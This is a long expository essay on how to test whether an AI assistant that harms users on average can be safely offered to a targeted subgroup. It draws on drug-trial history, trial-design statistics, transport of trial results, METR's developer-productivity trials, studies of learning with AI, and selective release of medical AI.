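Drotrecogin alfa, sold as Xigris, is a man-made version of a human protein that limits blood clotting. Eli Lilly tested it in PROWESS, a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 25% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 31% on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports that further analysis suggested only the sickest patients had benefited, those with more than one failing organ or a score above 24 on APACHE II, a 71-point scale of the risk of death. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug only for patients with a high risk of death. According to *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a study of the drug's use in Britain, the FDA's advisers had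 split 10 to 10.

A new trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, began in 2008 and randomised 1,697 patients with septic shock, a group the approval covered. After 28 days, 26.4% of those on the drug had died, compared with 24.2% on placebo. Among patients with an APACHE II score of 25 or more, the death rates after 90 days were 42.6% on the drug and 42.3% on placebo. Eli Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide in October 2011, almost ten years after its approval (FDA, 2011).

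The PRAISE trial tested amlodipine, a drug that relaxes blood vessels, in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. Of those on amlodipine, 39% died or had a major cardiovascular event that put them in hospital, compared with 42% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had planned to look separately at patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary artery disease, and in this group amlodipine appeared to cut the risk of death by 46%. The p-value for the difference in effect between patients with and without coronary artery disease was 0.004. Doctors also had an explanation, which was that these patients might have spasms in the heart's small blood vessels that amlodipine could relieve. Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026) call this an "imagined mechanism" in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights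 or Influence the Response*.

PRAISE-2 then tested amlodipine in 1,654 patients of this kind, with the same protocol, dose and group of investigators. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on placebo. The risk of death was 9% higher with the drug, and the 95% interval, from 8% lower to 29% higher, rules out a reduction close to 46%. Packer and colleagues list three other heart-failure trials that found no overall benefit but did find significant differences between planned subgroups. Later trials of similar drugs confirmed none of these differences.

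### Two markers that did

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein that helps some tumours grow. Thatcher, Chang and colleagues, in *Gefitinib plus best supportive care in previously treated patients*, report the ISEL trial, which gave gefitinib to 1,129 patients with advanced lung cancer and a placebo to 563. Median survival was 5.6 months on gefitinib and 5.1 on the placebo, not a significant difference. Patients who had never smoked seemed to live longer on gefitinib (8.9 months against 6.1), and so did patients of Asian origin (9.5 against 5.5).

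The next trial, IPASS, recruited 1,217 patients in East Asia who had never smoked or had smoked only lightly, and compared gefitinib with chemotherapy. *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reports how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. The medians were almost identical, at 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy, although gefitinib did better over the whole follow-up. Tumour tests showed that gefitinib had opposite effects, compared with chemotherapy, in patients with and without mutations in the EGFR gene. The third column shows the rate at which patients on gefitinib got worse or died, divided by the rate on chemotherapy.

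| Tumour | Patients | Relative rate (95% interval) | Responded to gefitinib | Responded to chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| No mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |

The change of sign is clear. Even the less certain of the two effects is about five standard errors from zero, and Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value below one in a million. New trials in patients with the mutation also favored gefitinib. CancerNetwork reported a relative rate of 0.357 in one. In another, with 177 patients, HCPLive reported that the median time before the cancer got worse was 9.2 months on gefitinib and 6.3 on chemotherapy.

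"Harm" here means doing worse than on chemotherapy, not worse than with no treatment. Longer follow-up of the IPASS patients found no significant difference in overall survival between gefitinib and chemotherapy, with or without the mutation. Among patients with the mutation, this is probably because 64% of those who started on chemotherapy later took a drug of the same type as gefitinib.

Abacavir, an HIV drug, is an example of excluding a few people from a treatment that suits most. It causes an immune reaction in 5% to 8% of patients, which can be life-threatening if they take the drug again. In 2002, two research groups independently linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B\*5701. *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) describes the PREDICT-1 trial, which tested the targeting rule by randomising 1,956 patients in 19 countries.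 Half had a gene test before treatment, and those with the variant did not get abacavir. The other half got abacavir without waiting for a test.

A skin test confirmed reactions in 2.7% of the unscreened patients and in none of the screened ones. Only 47.9% of unscreened patients with the variant had a confirmed reaction, so for each patient the rule protected, it kept abacavir from about one other who would have tolerated it.

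### What separated the successes from the failures

Neither the size of the first estimate, careful planning, nor having an explanation separates the two successes from the two failures. Amlodipine was one of the failures, even though it had appeared to cut deaths by almost half and the PRAISE researchers had chosen their subgroup in advance and balanced the random assignment within it.

The successful markers were closer to the cause of the effect, and the evidence for them came from several sources. The mutation alters the protein that gefitinib blocks, and in earlier studies without control groups, 55% to 82% of patients with it had responded to drugs of this type. Several independent studies had linked HLA-B\*5701 to abacavir reactions, and every patient with a reaction confirmed by a skin test had carried it. APACHE II, by contrast, estimates how likely a patient is to die. Ranieri and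 colleagues point out that its designers did not intend it for choosing who should get a treatment.

This is easier to see after the results are in, and four drugs are a small sample. Nitroglycerin for stroke also had a plausible mechanism, and it failed. A known mechanism and a sharp marker are good reasons to expect a new trial to succeed, but not to skip it.

Most traits a provider can measure are more like smoking history than like the EGFR mutation. Never-smokers are more likely to have the mutation, which probably explains why they seemed to gain in ISEL. But in IPASS, where everyone had smoked little or not at all, 40% of the tumours with a usable test result had no mutation, and those patients did much worse on gefitinib. A researcher quoted by CancerNetwork warned that selecting patients by such clinical traits could harm those without the mutation. A rule based on earlier exam marks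 could fail in the same way if marks only roughly predict who will learn from an assistant's hints and who will copy its answers.

### The equivalent trial for an assistant

Before recruiting anyone, the provider should write down the targeting rule and its exact cut-off, the model version and its instructions, the outcome it will measure, and the result that would count as success. The model has to stay the same throughout the trial, because a new version could have different effects.

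If the search produced several promising groups, the provider also has to choose which one to test. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, compared ways of choosing in simulated trials where a treatment harmed a hidden group. The smallest qualifying group included only 24% to 36% of the people harmed, while the largest included 84% to 90% of them but also more than half of everyone else. They preferred the largest group whose estimated effect was within 20% of the most extreme estimate, which was about the right size. A provider looking for people who gain faces a similar choice.

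The outcome should not depend on anyone's impression of whether the assistant helped. In PREDICT-1, doctors diagnosed a reaction in 3.4% of the screened patients, but skin tests confirmed none of these reactions. Students will know whether they have the assistant, but the people marking their exams don't have to know. It also matters when the outcome is measured. In PROWESS, drotrecogin's benefit was no longer significant after three months.

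The trial could then run as follows:

1. Record the baseline traits of every applicant. In IPASS, only 36% of patients had a usable mutation result, which left the most important comparison with a third of the sample.
2. Apply the rule to identify the served group.
3. Give a random half of that group access to the assistant.
4. Draw a smaller random sample from everyone else and give half of them access too.
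5. Judge the rule by the effect in the served group, and use the other sample to check whether the rule turns away people who would gain.

Randomising the rule itself, as PREDICT-1 did, would take many more people than randomising access within the served group. Suppose the rule serves 30% of applicants, who gain 0.2 SD. If the provider compares applicants under the rule with applicants who get nothing, the 70% whom the rule excludes have no access in either group, so the average difference is only 0.06 SD. Detecting it takes about 11,700 applicants, compared with about 3,500 when access is randomised within the served group. Comparing the rule with access for everyone would need fewer people, but universal access is the wrong benchmark for a harmful assistant.

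### How many people the trial needs

With n people in each half of the served group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) SDs. A two-sided 5% test requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a 90% chance of passing, the true gain has to be a further 1.28 standard errors above that threshold. So a gain of d SDs requires

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21/d²

| True gain (SD) | People in each half | Total randomised | Applicants to screen if the group is 30% |
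|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 234 | 468 | 1,560 |
| 0.2 | 526 | 1,052 | 3,507 |
| 0.1 | 2,102 | 4,204 | 14,013 |
| 0.05 | 8,406 | 16,812 | 56,040 |

In the exam case, the favourable group gains 0.142 SD and makes up 38% of users, so the trial needs 1,041 people in each half and about 5,500 applicants. A provider with 1,000 students a year would take more than five years to find them. It would have to run the trial jointly with other providers or accept that it can't confirm the rule.

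The provider should size the trial to detect the smallest gain that would make the assistant worth offering, rather than the gain estimated in the search, which selection optimism has probably inflated. If the search estimate is 0.2 SD but the true gain is 0.12 SD, a trial with 526 people in each half has only a 49% chance of detecting it.

Other features of the trial can change these numbers a lot. If a pretest has a correlation of 0.7 with the exam, adjusting for it cuts the number needed in each half of the trial from 526 to 268. The saving will be smaller if the rule selects people by that same pretest, because their pretest scores will be more alike. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals, as in the Turkish trial, raises the number. With 25 pupils in a class and 10% of the variation in marks lying between classes, each half needs about 1,800 pupils instead of 526.

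The sample from outside the served group can be smaller because the difference between the two groups should be large. If outsiders lose 0.2 SD while the served group gains 0.2, then 200 outsiders with access and 200 without would give a 93% chance of showing that the effects differ. But 200 people would get an assistant that will probably harm them. This is easier to justify if the assistant is already on sale, since many of the outsiders would have used it anyway and half of them lose access to it in the trial.

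### Recruiting only the people expected to gain

A trial with an enrichment design recruits only people who seem likely to benefit, as PRAISE-2, PROWESS-SHOCK and the later gefitinib trials did. The advantage is that people who don't benefit can't dilute the result. If the other 70% of applicants lose even 0.09 SD each, a trial that recruits everyone will show an average effect close to zero, no matter how many people it enrolls.

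An enrichment trial recruits only users the rule would serve, so it gives the provider no evidence about anyone else. If those users benefit, the rule may be right, or the assistant may now help everyone and the rule may be excluding people needlessly. The second possibility is less likely when the assistant has already done clear harm on average, so a modest sample of users the rule would exclude is enough to check it.

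A compromise is to start with everyone, look at the data partway through, and then recruit only from the groups that still look promising. The provider must specify in advance how it will decide, and must count each extra chance to declare success against its 5% error rate. Testing the groups in a fixed order avoids dividing that rate between them. Mallal and colleagues used a fixed order for their two outcomes, testing the difference in clinically diagnosed reactions only if the difference in confirmed reactions was significant. A provider could test the top 20% of users first, then the top 40% only if the top 20% had passed, each at the full 5%.

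### Stopping for harm in one group

Researchers usually check a trial partway through and stop it if the treatment looks harmful. They normally check the average effect over all participants, which can hide serious harm to a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one check at the halfway point. The treatment harmed 10% of participants by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, and the trial stopped less than 20% of the time. If the researchers had known which people were at risk and applied the same test to them separately, the trial would have stopped more than 99% of the time.

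Adam and colleagues propose a method called CLASH for trials in which researchers don't know who is at risk. At each check, a machine-learning model estimates the treatment's effect on each participant from the other participants' data. CLASH converts that estimate into a probability that the treatment harms the person by more than some minimum amount, and repeats the usual stopping test with each person weighted by that probability. People who are probably unharmed get little weight, so they no longer dilute the result. In large samples, this comes close to testing only the people the treatment harms, but the model may not be able to identify them in small samples.

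In a trial of a fixed rule, the provider already knows the two main groups and should check them separately. It could also use CLASH within the served group to look for people the rule includes by mistake. Adam and colleagues stress that researchers can stop a trial for the harmed group and continue it for everyone else, and that stopping it altogether could keep some people from benefiting.

The usual threshold, an estimate 2.37 standard errors from zero, is too strict for the outside sample. With 400 outsiders and a true loss of 0.2 SD, a halfway check of the kind Adam and colleagues simulated would stop the trial only about 17% of the time. The threshold is strict because mistakenly stopping a trial of a useful treatment is a serious error. But the provider does not plan to serve outsiders anyway, so it would lose only some information from a mistaken stop. With a threshold of 1.28 standard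 errors, the check would detect the harm 55% of the time and stop a harmless trial 10% of the time.

### How much proof to ask for

How sure a provider should be before it serves a group depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the exam provider is considering the favourable group. If the finding is real, members gain b = 1.42 points on average. If it is not, assume that they lose h = 0.9 points, like users in general. Let p be the probability that the finding is real, and let w be the number of times worse it is to cause the loss of a point than to miss the gain of one. Serving the group is then the better choice if pb is greater than (1 − p)wh, which means

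p > wh / (b + wh)

| How much worse a point lost is than a point missed (w) | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 39% |
| 2 times | 56% |
| 5 times | 76% |
| 10 times | 86% |
| 30 times | 95% |

A provider that cares only about the average mark should therefore act on fairly weak evidence, and one that insists on being 95% sure treats losing a point as 30 times worse than failing to gain one. Providers do have reasons to set w well above 1. They are responsible for harm they cause, users may not notice that they are learning less, and a mistaken rule can stay in force for years, as the restriction on drotrecogin did. A weight of 30 seems hard to defend for exam marks, though perhaps not for outcomes such as self-harm.

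A statistically significant result does not by itself make p 95%. In the earlier example where only one group in 100 truly gains, a group that passed an uncorrected search had a 15% chance of truly gaining. This is below every figure in the table, so the provider should not serve the group on that evidence, whatever weight it puts on harm.

In a confirmatory trial with 90% power, a group that truly gains passes 90% of the time, while a group that does not gain passes at most 2.5% of the time. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the gain is real by at least 36. This raises the probability from 15% to at least 86%, which is just enough if w is 10. If the probability had been 50% beforehand, passing would raise it to 97%. Failing would lower the 15% to about 2%, but in a trial with only 50% power it would lower it only to 8%, so a small trial can leave almost as much uncertainty as before.

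The same reasoning explains why an imperfect test was good enough for abacavir. About 48% of patients with the gene variant react to the drug and 52% do not. Withholding the drug from all of them is right if a reaction is at least 1.1 times as bad as having to take a different drug. A reaction is clearly much worse than that, because it can be dangerous and other HIV drugs exist. Excluding a small group from a treatment that works can require much less proof than giving a small group a treatment that harms on average.

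### What drug regulators ask for

Under European guidance from 2019, as León and Anderson summarise it, regulators should check whether a drug's benefit holds across all relevant subgroups and exclude from the approval any group in which it does not. A claim about a subgroup is credible only if it was plausible beforehand and has been replicated, and the guidance includes a warning about selection optimism. Statisticians have also proposed extending an approval to patients without a marker only if data from those patients estimate the effect reliably and show that it is large enough to matter.

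American and European regulators both approved drotrecogin for a restricted group without a replication, but they attached different conditions. The FDA asked for further trials in the patients its restriction had left out, who were less severely ill adults and children. Both trials stopped early because success looked unlikely, and neither was designed to test the benefit in the approved group. The European approval was "under exceptional circumstances". According to EMA's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy*, this meant that the evidence was less complete than usual and that the agency had to review the drug every year. After one of these reviews, in 2007, the agency concluded that there was enough doubt to justify a new placebo-controlled trial, and PROWESS-SHOCK followed.

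By then, doctors were already using the drug, so Ranieri and colleagues had to look for hospitals that did not regularly give it to their patients. A provider that releases an assistant to a group that seems likely to benefit, and promises a trial later, would have a similar problem, because people who already have the assistant may refuse to join a trial in which they could lose it. Randomising access is easier before the release, when nobody has the assistant yet.

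European guidance and the FDA's decision both concern drugs that had first shown a benefit in the whole trial population. A provider whose assistant does harm on average has no such benefit to start from, so the case for serving anyone rests entirely on evidence from the served group. Drotrecogin had shown a significant overall reduction in deaths and still failed in the patients who were expected to benefit most. It would be strange to accept a lower standard of proof for an assistant that does harm on average, at least where the harm is serious. For low-stakes uses, where w is close to 1, a provider could reasonably act on a single trial if it had good reasons beforehand to expect the served group to benefit.

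## Whether a rule that worked in a trial works in real use

A confirmatory trial can show that an assistant benefits the group it serves, but only for people like the participants, using one version of the assistant, for the length of the trial. The fifth premise is that the benefit persists when other people use the assistant under ordinary conditions. Applying a trial's estimate to such a setting is called transport, and it can fail even if the assistant doesn't change.

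### Reweighting a trial to fit new users

Suppose 80% of the served group in a trial had used AI assistants before and 20% were new to them. Access raised the experienced users' marks by 6 points and lowered the new users' marks by 4, so the group gained 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points on average. After release, the provider applies the same rule, but only 30% of the people the rule admits are experienced. The assistant affects each kind of user as it did in the trial, but the served group now loses a point on average, because 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1. The rule does net harm whenever fewer than 40% of the people served are experienced.

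A provider that recorded experience in the trial could have predicted this. The average effect in a target population is

τ_target = Σₓ τ(x) × p_target(x)

where p_target(x) is the share of that population with traits x. The trial supplies τ(x), so the provider needs to know the new users' traits but not their marks. It could also improve the rule by serving only the experienced users.

The formula works only if x includes every trait that both changes the effect and differs in frequency between the trial and the target population. A trait that meets just one of these conditions can be left out. Researchers can compare the two populations on the traits they recorded, but they can't use the trial's data to detect a difference in a trait that nobody measured.

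Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the trial had 1,000 people in the served group, half of them with access, and marks had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 4-point gain has a standard error of 0.63. The reweighted estimate relies heavily on the 200 new users, so its standard error is 1.01 and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1. If the trial had included no new users, the provider could not have used the formula because it would have had no estimate for them.

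The score a rule relies on can also be less accurate in a new place. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a model that many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis. Its developer had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A score that ranks users by expected gain could lose accuracy in the same way, although the sepsis model predicts an illness rather than the effect of a treatment.

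### When transport is possible

Reweighting by every recorded trait is not always right. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to find the correct adjustment from a causal diagram. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, then marks every variable that might behave differently in the target population. If a set of recorded baseline traits blocks every route from those marks to the outcome, reweighting by that set gives the right answer. For an AI assistant, the correct adjustment therefore depends on what kind of change occurs between the trial and real use.

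| What differs in real use | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| The share of experienced users | Reweight by experience |
| Only how people rate their own experience | Use the trial's estimate unchanged |
| How people use the assistant once they have it | Reweight by manner of use, if the trial allows a fair comparison |
| How the assistant itself affects marks | Collect new data |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose one company's staff are as experienced as the trial's participants but rate their own experience lower. Reweighting by these ratings would wrongly lower the estimate.

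In the third row, the provider can count the people who copy answers after release, and it doesn't need to randomise anyone to do so. But it also has to know from the trial how copying affects marks, and people who copy may differ from people who ask for hints in ways nobody recorded.

Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that if their method finds no valid adjustment, none exists under the assumptions in the diagram. The diagram is the weak point, because leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both places, and the analyst usually has to defend that assumption without data.

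### Allowing for what nobody measured

If a trait was not measured, the provider can still ask how much it would have to matter. For a trait that people either have or lack,

τ_target = τ_trial + δ × (q_target − q_trial)

where δ is the difference in effect between people with the trait and people without it, and each q is the share who have it. In the example, this is 4 + 10 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1. The next table applies the formula to the favourable group in the exam case, which gained 1.42 points.

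| Difference in effect between people with and without the trait | Shift in the trait's frequency that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 71 percentage points |
| 5 points | 28 percentage points |
| 10 points | 14 percentage points |

The provider then has to judge whether such a trait probably exists. A shift of 71 points would be very unusual, but a shift of 14 points could easily happen when an assistant tested on volunteers is given to a whole school.

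The provider can also calculate bounds on the average effect. Suppose 20% of the people served after release are of a kind that the trial never included, and the provider is confident that access lowers nobody's outcome by more than 10 points. If the other 80% gain 4 points on average, the average gain across everyone served is at least 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. If the only limit on the loss were the 100-point scale, the lower bound would be −16.8 points, which is too low to be useful.

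### METR's trials of software developers

Two trials by METR suggest that an assistant's effect can change sign within a year. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they already contributed to. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

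The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, but mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues used screen recordings and interviews to identify five likely causes of the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to newer projects, unfamiliar code or future AI systems.

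METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Negative figures in the table mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

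Neither of the later results rules out an effect of zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than the estimates, because many of the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

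Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% for 70% of tasks and by 50% for the rest, and that all tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 18.5% of total time, but if developers submit only tasks from the first group, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

### What changed between the two trials

By late 2025, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task while the developer does something else. This made the results less reliable, because developers working on several tasks at once found it hard to say how long each had taken.

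The people and projects had changed too. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Becker and colleagues' explanation of the slowdown suggests that these developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated time saving was smaller. The gap is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

Comparing the returning developers' results with the earlier ones keeps the people roughly the same. The change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the two intervals, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Better tools are the most natural explanation, but these developers had also gained practice with AI. The comparison is also imperfect because six of the original 16 developers are missing and those who returned chose new tasks.

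People became less willing to take part, mostly because they expected more of AI, according to METR, but also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Some developers said they now attempt different kinds of tasks with AI, so time saved may no longer measure what AI is worth to them. A survey by METR (2026) therefore asked separately about the speed and value of people's work.

An employer that withheld AI from experienced developers because of the first trial would have had good evidence for this rule in mid-2025. By the end of the year, the rule was probably slowing those developers down. A trial limited to the people who still received AI under the rule would not have revealed this.

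METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer design that avoids some of these problems. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model. Each got one of two Anthropic models at random, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI.

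Other recent estimates suggest large gains but rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied economic models to that figure and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

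### Two studies of learning that disagree

Research on learning also found effects with opposite signs in different settings. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College, a selective American college. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI.

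Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those without it, or 0.27 SD (0.25 in a March 2026 draft). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only 68% of the students with access used AI, and the estimated effect on those who did was about 0.40 SD. An assistant could therefore do less good where fewer people choose to use it. In one trial of AI note-taking tools, described in the review of expected and actual gains, doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits.

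Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. Using up to 30 months of records and pupils' own reports of when they first used generative AI, they compared the change in each adopter's results with the change among pupils who had never used it. Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were up 18% and they finished each assignment 19 minutes sooner, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were down 20%. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores in the two big entrance exams were 18% and 24% lower.

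These pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimates rely on the assumption that adopters' marks would otherwise have changed as much as other pupils' marks. The two groups had almost identical marks before adoption, which supports this assumption. But a pupil might have lost interest in school and started using AI at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that sharp falls in marks were very rare among pupils who weren't using AI, only five of whom saw their marks fall by more than 20% in six months.

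The size of the loss is still surprising, because the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of weekly study time. The researchers suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn and that pupils probably had AI do other schoolwork too. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its exact size.

How people used AI explains part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the students who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. In China, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them.

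But reweighting the American results by how students used AI would not produce the Chinese results. The American students who had AI do the work lost their early gains in essay quality once they no longer had it, which would suggest an effect near zero in China instead of a 20% fall. Chinese pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users got about the same exam results as non-users, but no better.

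Study length probably matters too. In China, the loss was small in the first month and grew for about six months, so a four-week trial might have missed most of it. The review also describes a randomised trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for the others. Contractor and Reyes followed up after only a week.

A rule based on ability, such as serving the strongest students, would have transferred badly between Middlebury and China. At Middlebury, the gains tended to be larger among students with higher grades and admission-test scores. In China, AI harmed the strongest pupils most. The third with the best earlier marks lost 24%, and the weakest third lost 16%.

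### People outside the served group

The formula for a rule's value assumes that the rule does not affect the people it turns away, but in practice it might. Served students may pass on answers to their friends, or a teacher may speed up because half the class has finished early. In the exam case, the rule served 38% of people and raised the average score across everyone by 0.54 points. If it also lowered the scores of the other 62% by an average of 0.87 points, the whole benefit would disappear.

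A trial that randomises individuals within a class can't measure the rule's side effects, because everyone in the class is exposed to them. To measure them, the provider would have to apply the rule in randomly chosen classes and give nobody access in the others. It could then compare the people the rule turns away with similar people in the other classes. Strömberg and colleagues did a rougher check, testing whether pupils who had never used AI did worse when more of their classmates used it, and found no sign that they did.

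People without access to one assistant may also use another. In the Chinese county, about 80% of pupils were using generative AI by June 2025. If people would switch to another chatbot, the effect of withholding a product depends on how the two compare, and a trial that kept its control group away from all AI doesn't estimate that difference.

### Keeping a random group without access

Once a provider follows its rule strictly, it no longer has a fair comparison group. It can create one by randomly withholding access from a small part of the served group for a while. Suppose the exam provider serves 5,000 people and withholds access from 500 of them. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is 10 × √(1/4,500 + 1/500), or 0.47 points. If the true gain is still 1.42, the 95% interval will typically run from about +0.5 to +2.3, which is enough to show that the rule still works.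 The 500 people miss out on that gain, which lowers the average gain across all 5,000 by 0.14 points.

This works much less well for small providers. A provider that serves 380 people and holds back 38 would have a standard error of 1.7 points, which is larger than the gain it is trying to monitor. It would have to pool its results with those of other providers or over several years.

METR's experience suggests that many people will refuse to go without an assistant they already like, so the provider may have to delay access for new users instead. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of AI assistants. One pointed out that such a delay need not be much of a burden, because companies often release products in stages anyway. But a delay of a few weeks can't reveal harm that takes months to build up, so some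 people would have to wait much longer.

The provider also needs some evidence about the people it turns away, since a rule can become too strict as well as too lenient. It could again give access to a small random sample of them, preferably only when it has a specific reason to think the effect has changed, such as a new model.

### When a new version needs a new trial

AI companies replace their models quickly. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Ten weeks later it published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with verifiable results. If a trial lasts a school term, the company could easily replace the tested model before the trial ends.

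Models can also change without a new name. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted, and could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update reaches everyone in a trial at once, the comparison remains fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. The comparison may be biased if the update reaches some people before others. The experts wanted companies to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

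Users can change as well as models. In China, the loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, and it fell by a similar amount among a fixed group of early adopters. Pupils or teachers may have adapted to AI, or the tools may have become less harmful. In either case, an estimate from 2023 would have been wrong by 2025, even for the same pupils.

A provider can't run a full trial after every update, and many updates don't need one. Making the assistant faster or fixing a display error is unlikely to change who learns from it. Changing how readily it gives full answers could matter a great deal, since the two tools in the Turkish school trial ran on the same model and differed mainly in their instructions. The provider should therefore decide whether an update needs a trial by whether it could change how the assistant helps or harms people, not by how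 much the model's test scores improve.

When an update might change the system's effect, the provider can randomly assign served users to the old version or the new one, as METR did in its pilot. Adding the difference between the versions to the old version's estimated effect gives an estimate of the new version's effect compared with no access. The standard error of this estimate grows with every update. If each of the two estimates being added has a standard error of 0.5 points, their sum has a standard error of 0.71.

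Detecting with this comparison that a new version eliminates the favourable group's gain would take as many people as the confirmatory trial, about 1,040 on each version. Detecting the loss of half the gain would take about 4,200 on each.

The provider needs a new trial against no access if the new version does clearly worse, if the estimate of the old version's effect is out of date, or if the sum of the estimates no longer rules out harm. It also needs one if it wants to extend access to people it has been turning away. Until the results are in, the provider can keep the served group on the version it tested, if the company still offers that version.

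## Whether to withhold the assistant from some users or change it for all

A provider whose rule works and keeps working still has to justify using it. The sixth premise is that selective access is permissible and better than the alternatives. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about AI systems that diagnose some patients less accurately than others.

### Delayed, expedited or selective release

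Medical AI often makes more mistakes on patients from groups that were rare in its training data. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes three options for a developer in this situation. The developer can delay release until the system works well for everyone, release it to everyone as soon as it works for most people, or release it only to the groups it serves well.

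Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is a University of Cambridge program that predicts how breast cancer patients will do on different treatments. Researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and offered it only to women. There is about one man with breast cancer for every 100 women, and biological differences make it risky to apply the women's results to men. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to leave men out because doing so did not worsen men's care, including them could have led to the wrong treatment, and waiting for more data on men would have denied help to a great many women.

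The harder case is DermAssist, a Google phone app that assesses skin conditions, including melanoma. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its model came from people with the darkest skin type. Google has not published results from real use, so Vandersluis and Savulescu ask what Google should do if the app helped light-skinned people and harmed dark-skinned ones. They reject releasing it to everyone, because that would sacrifice dark-skinned patients to benefit others, and they would rather release it only to light-skinned people than delay it. But if the only problem for dark-skinned users were more false alarms, and these led more of them to effective treatment, they would offer the app to everyone, with accurate error rates for each group.

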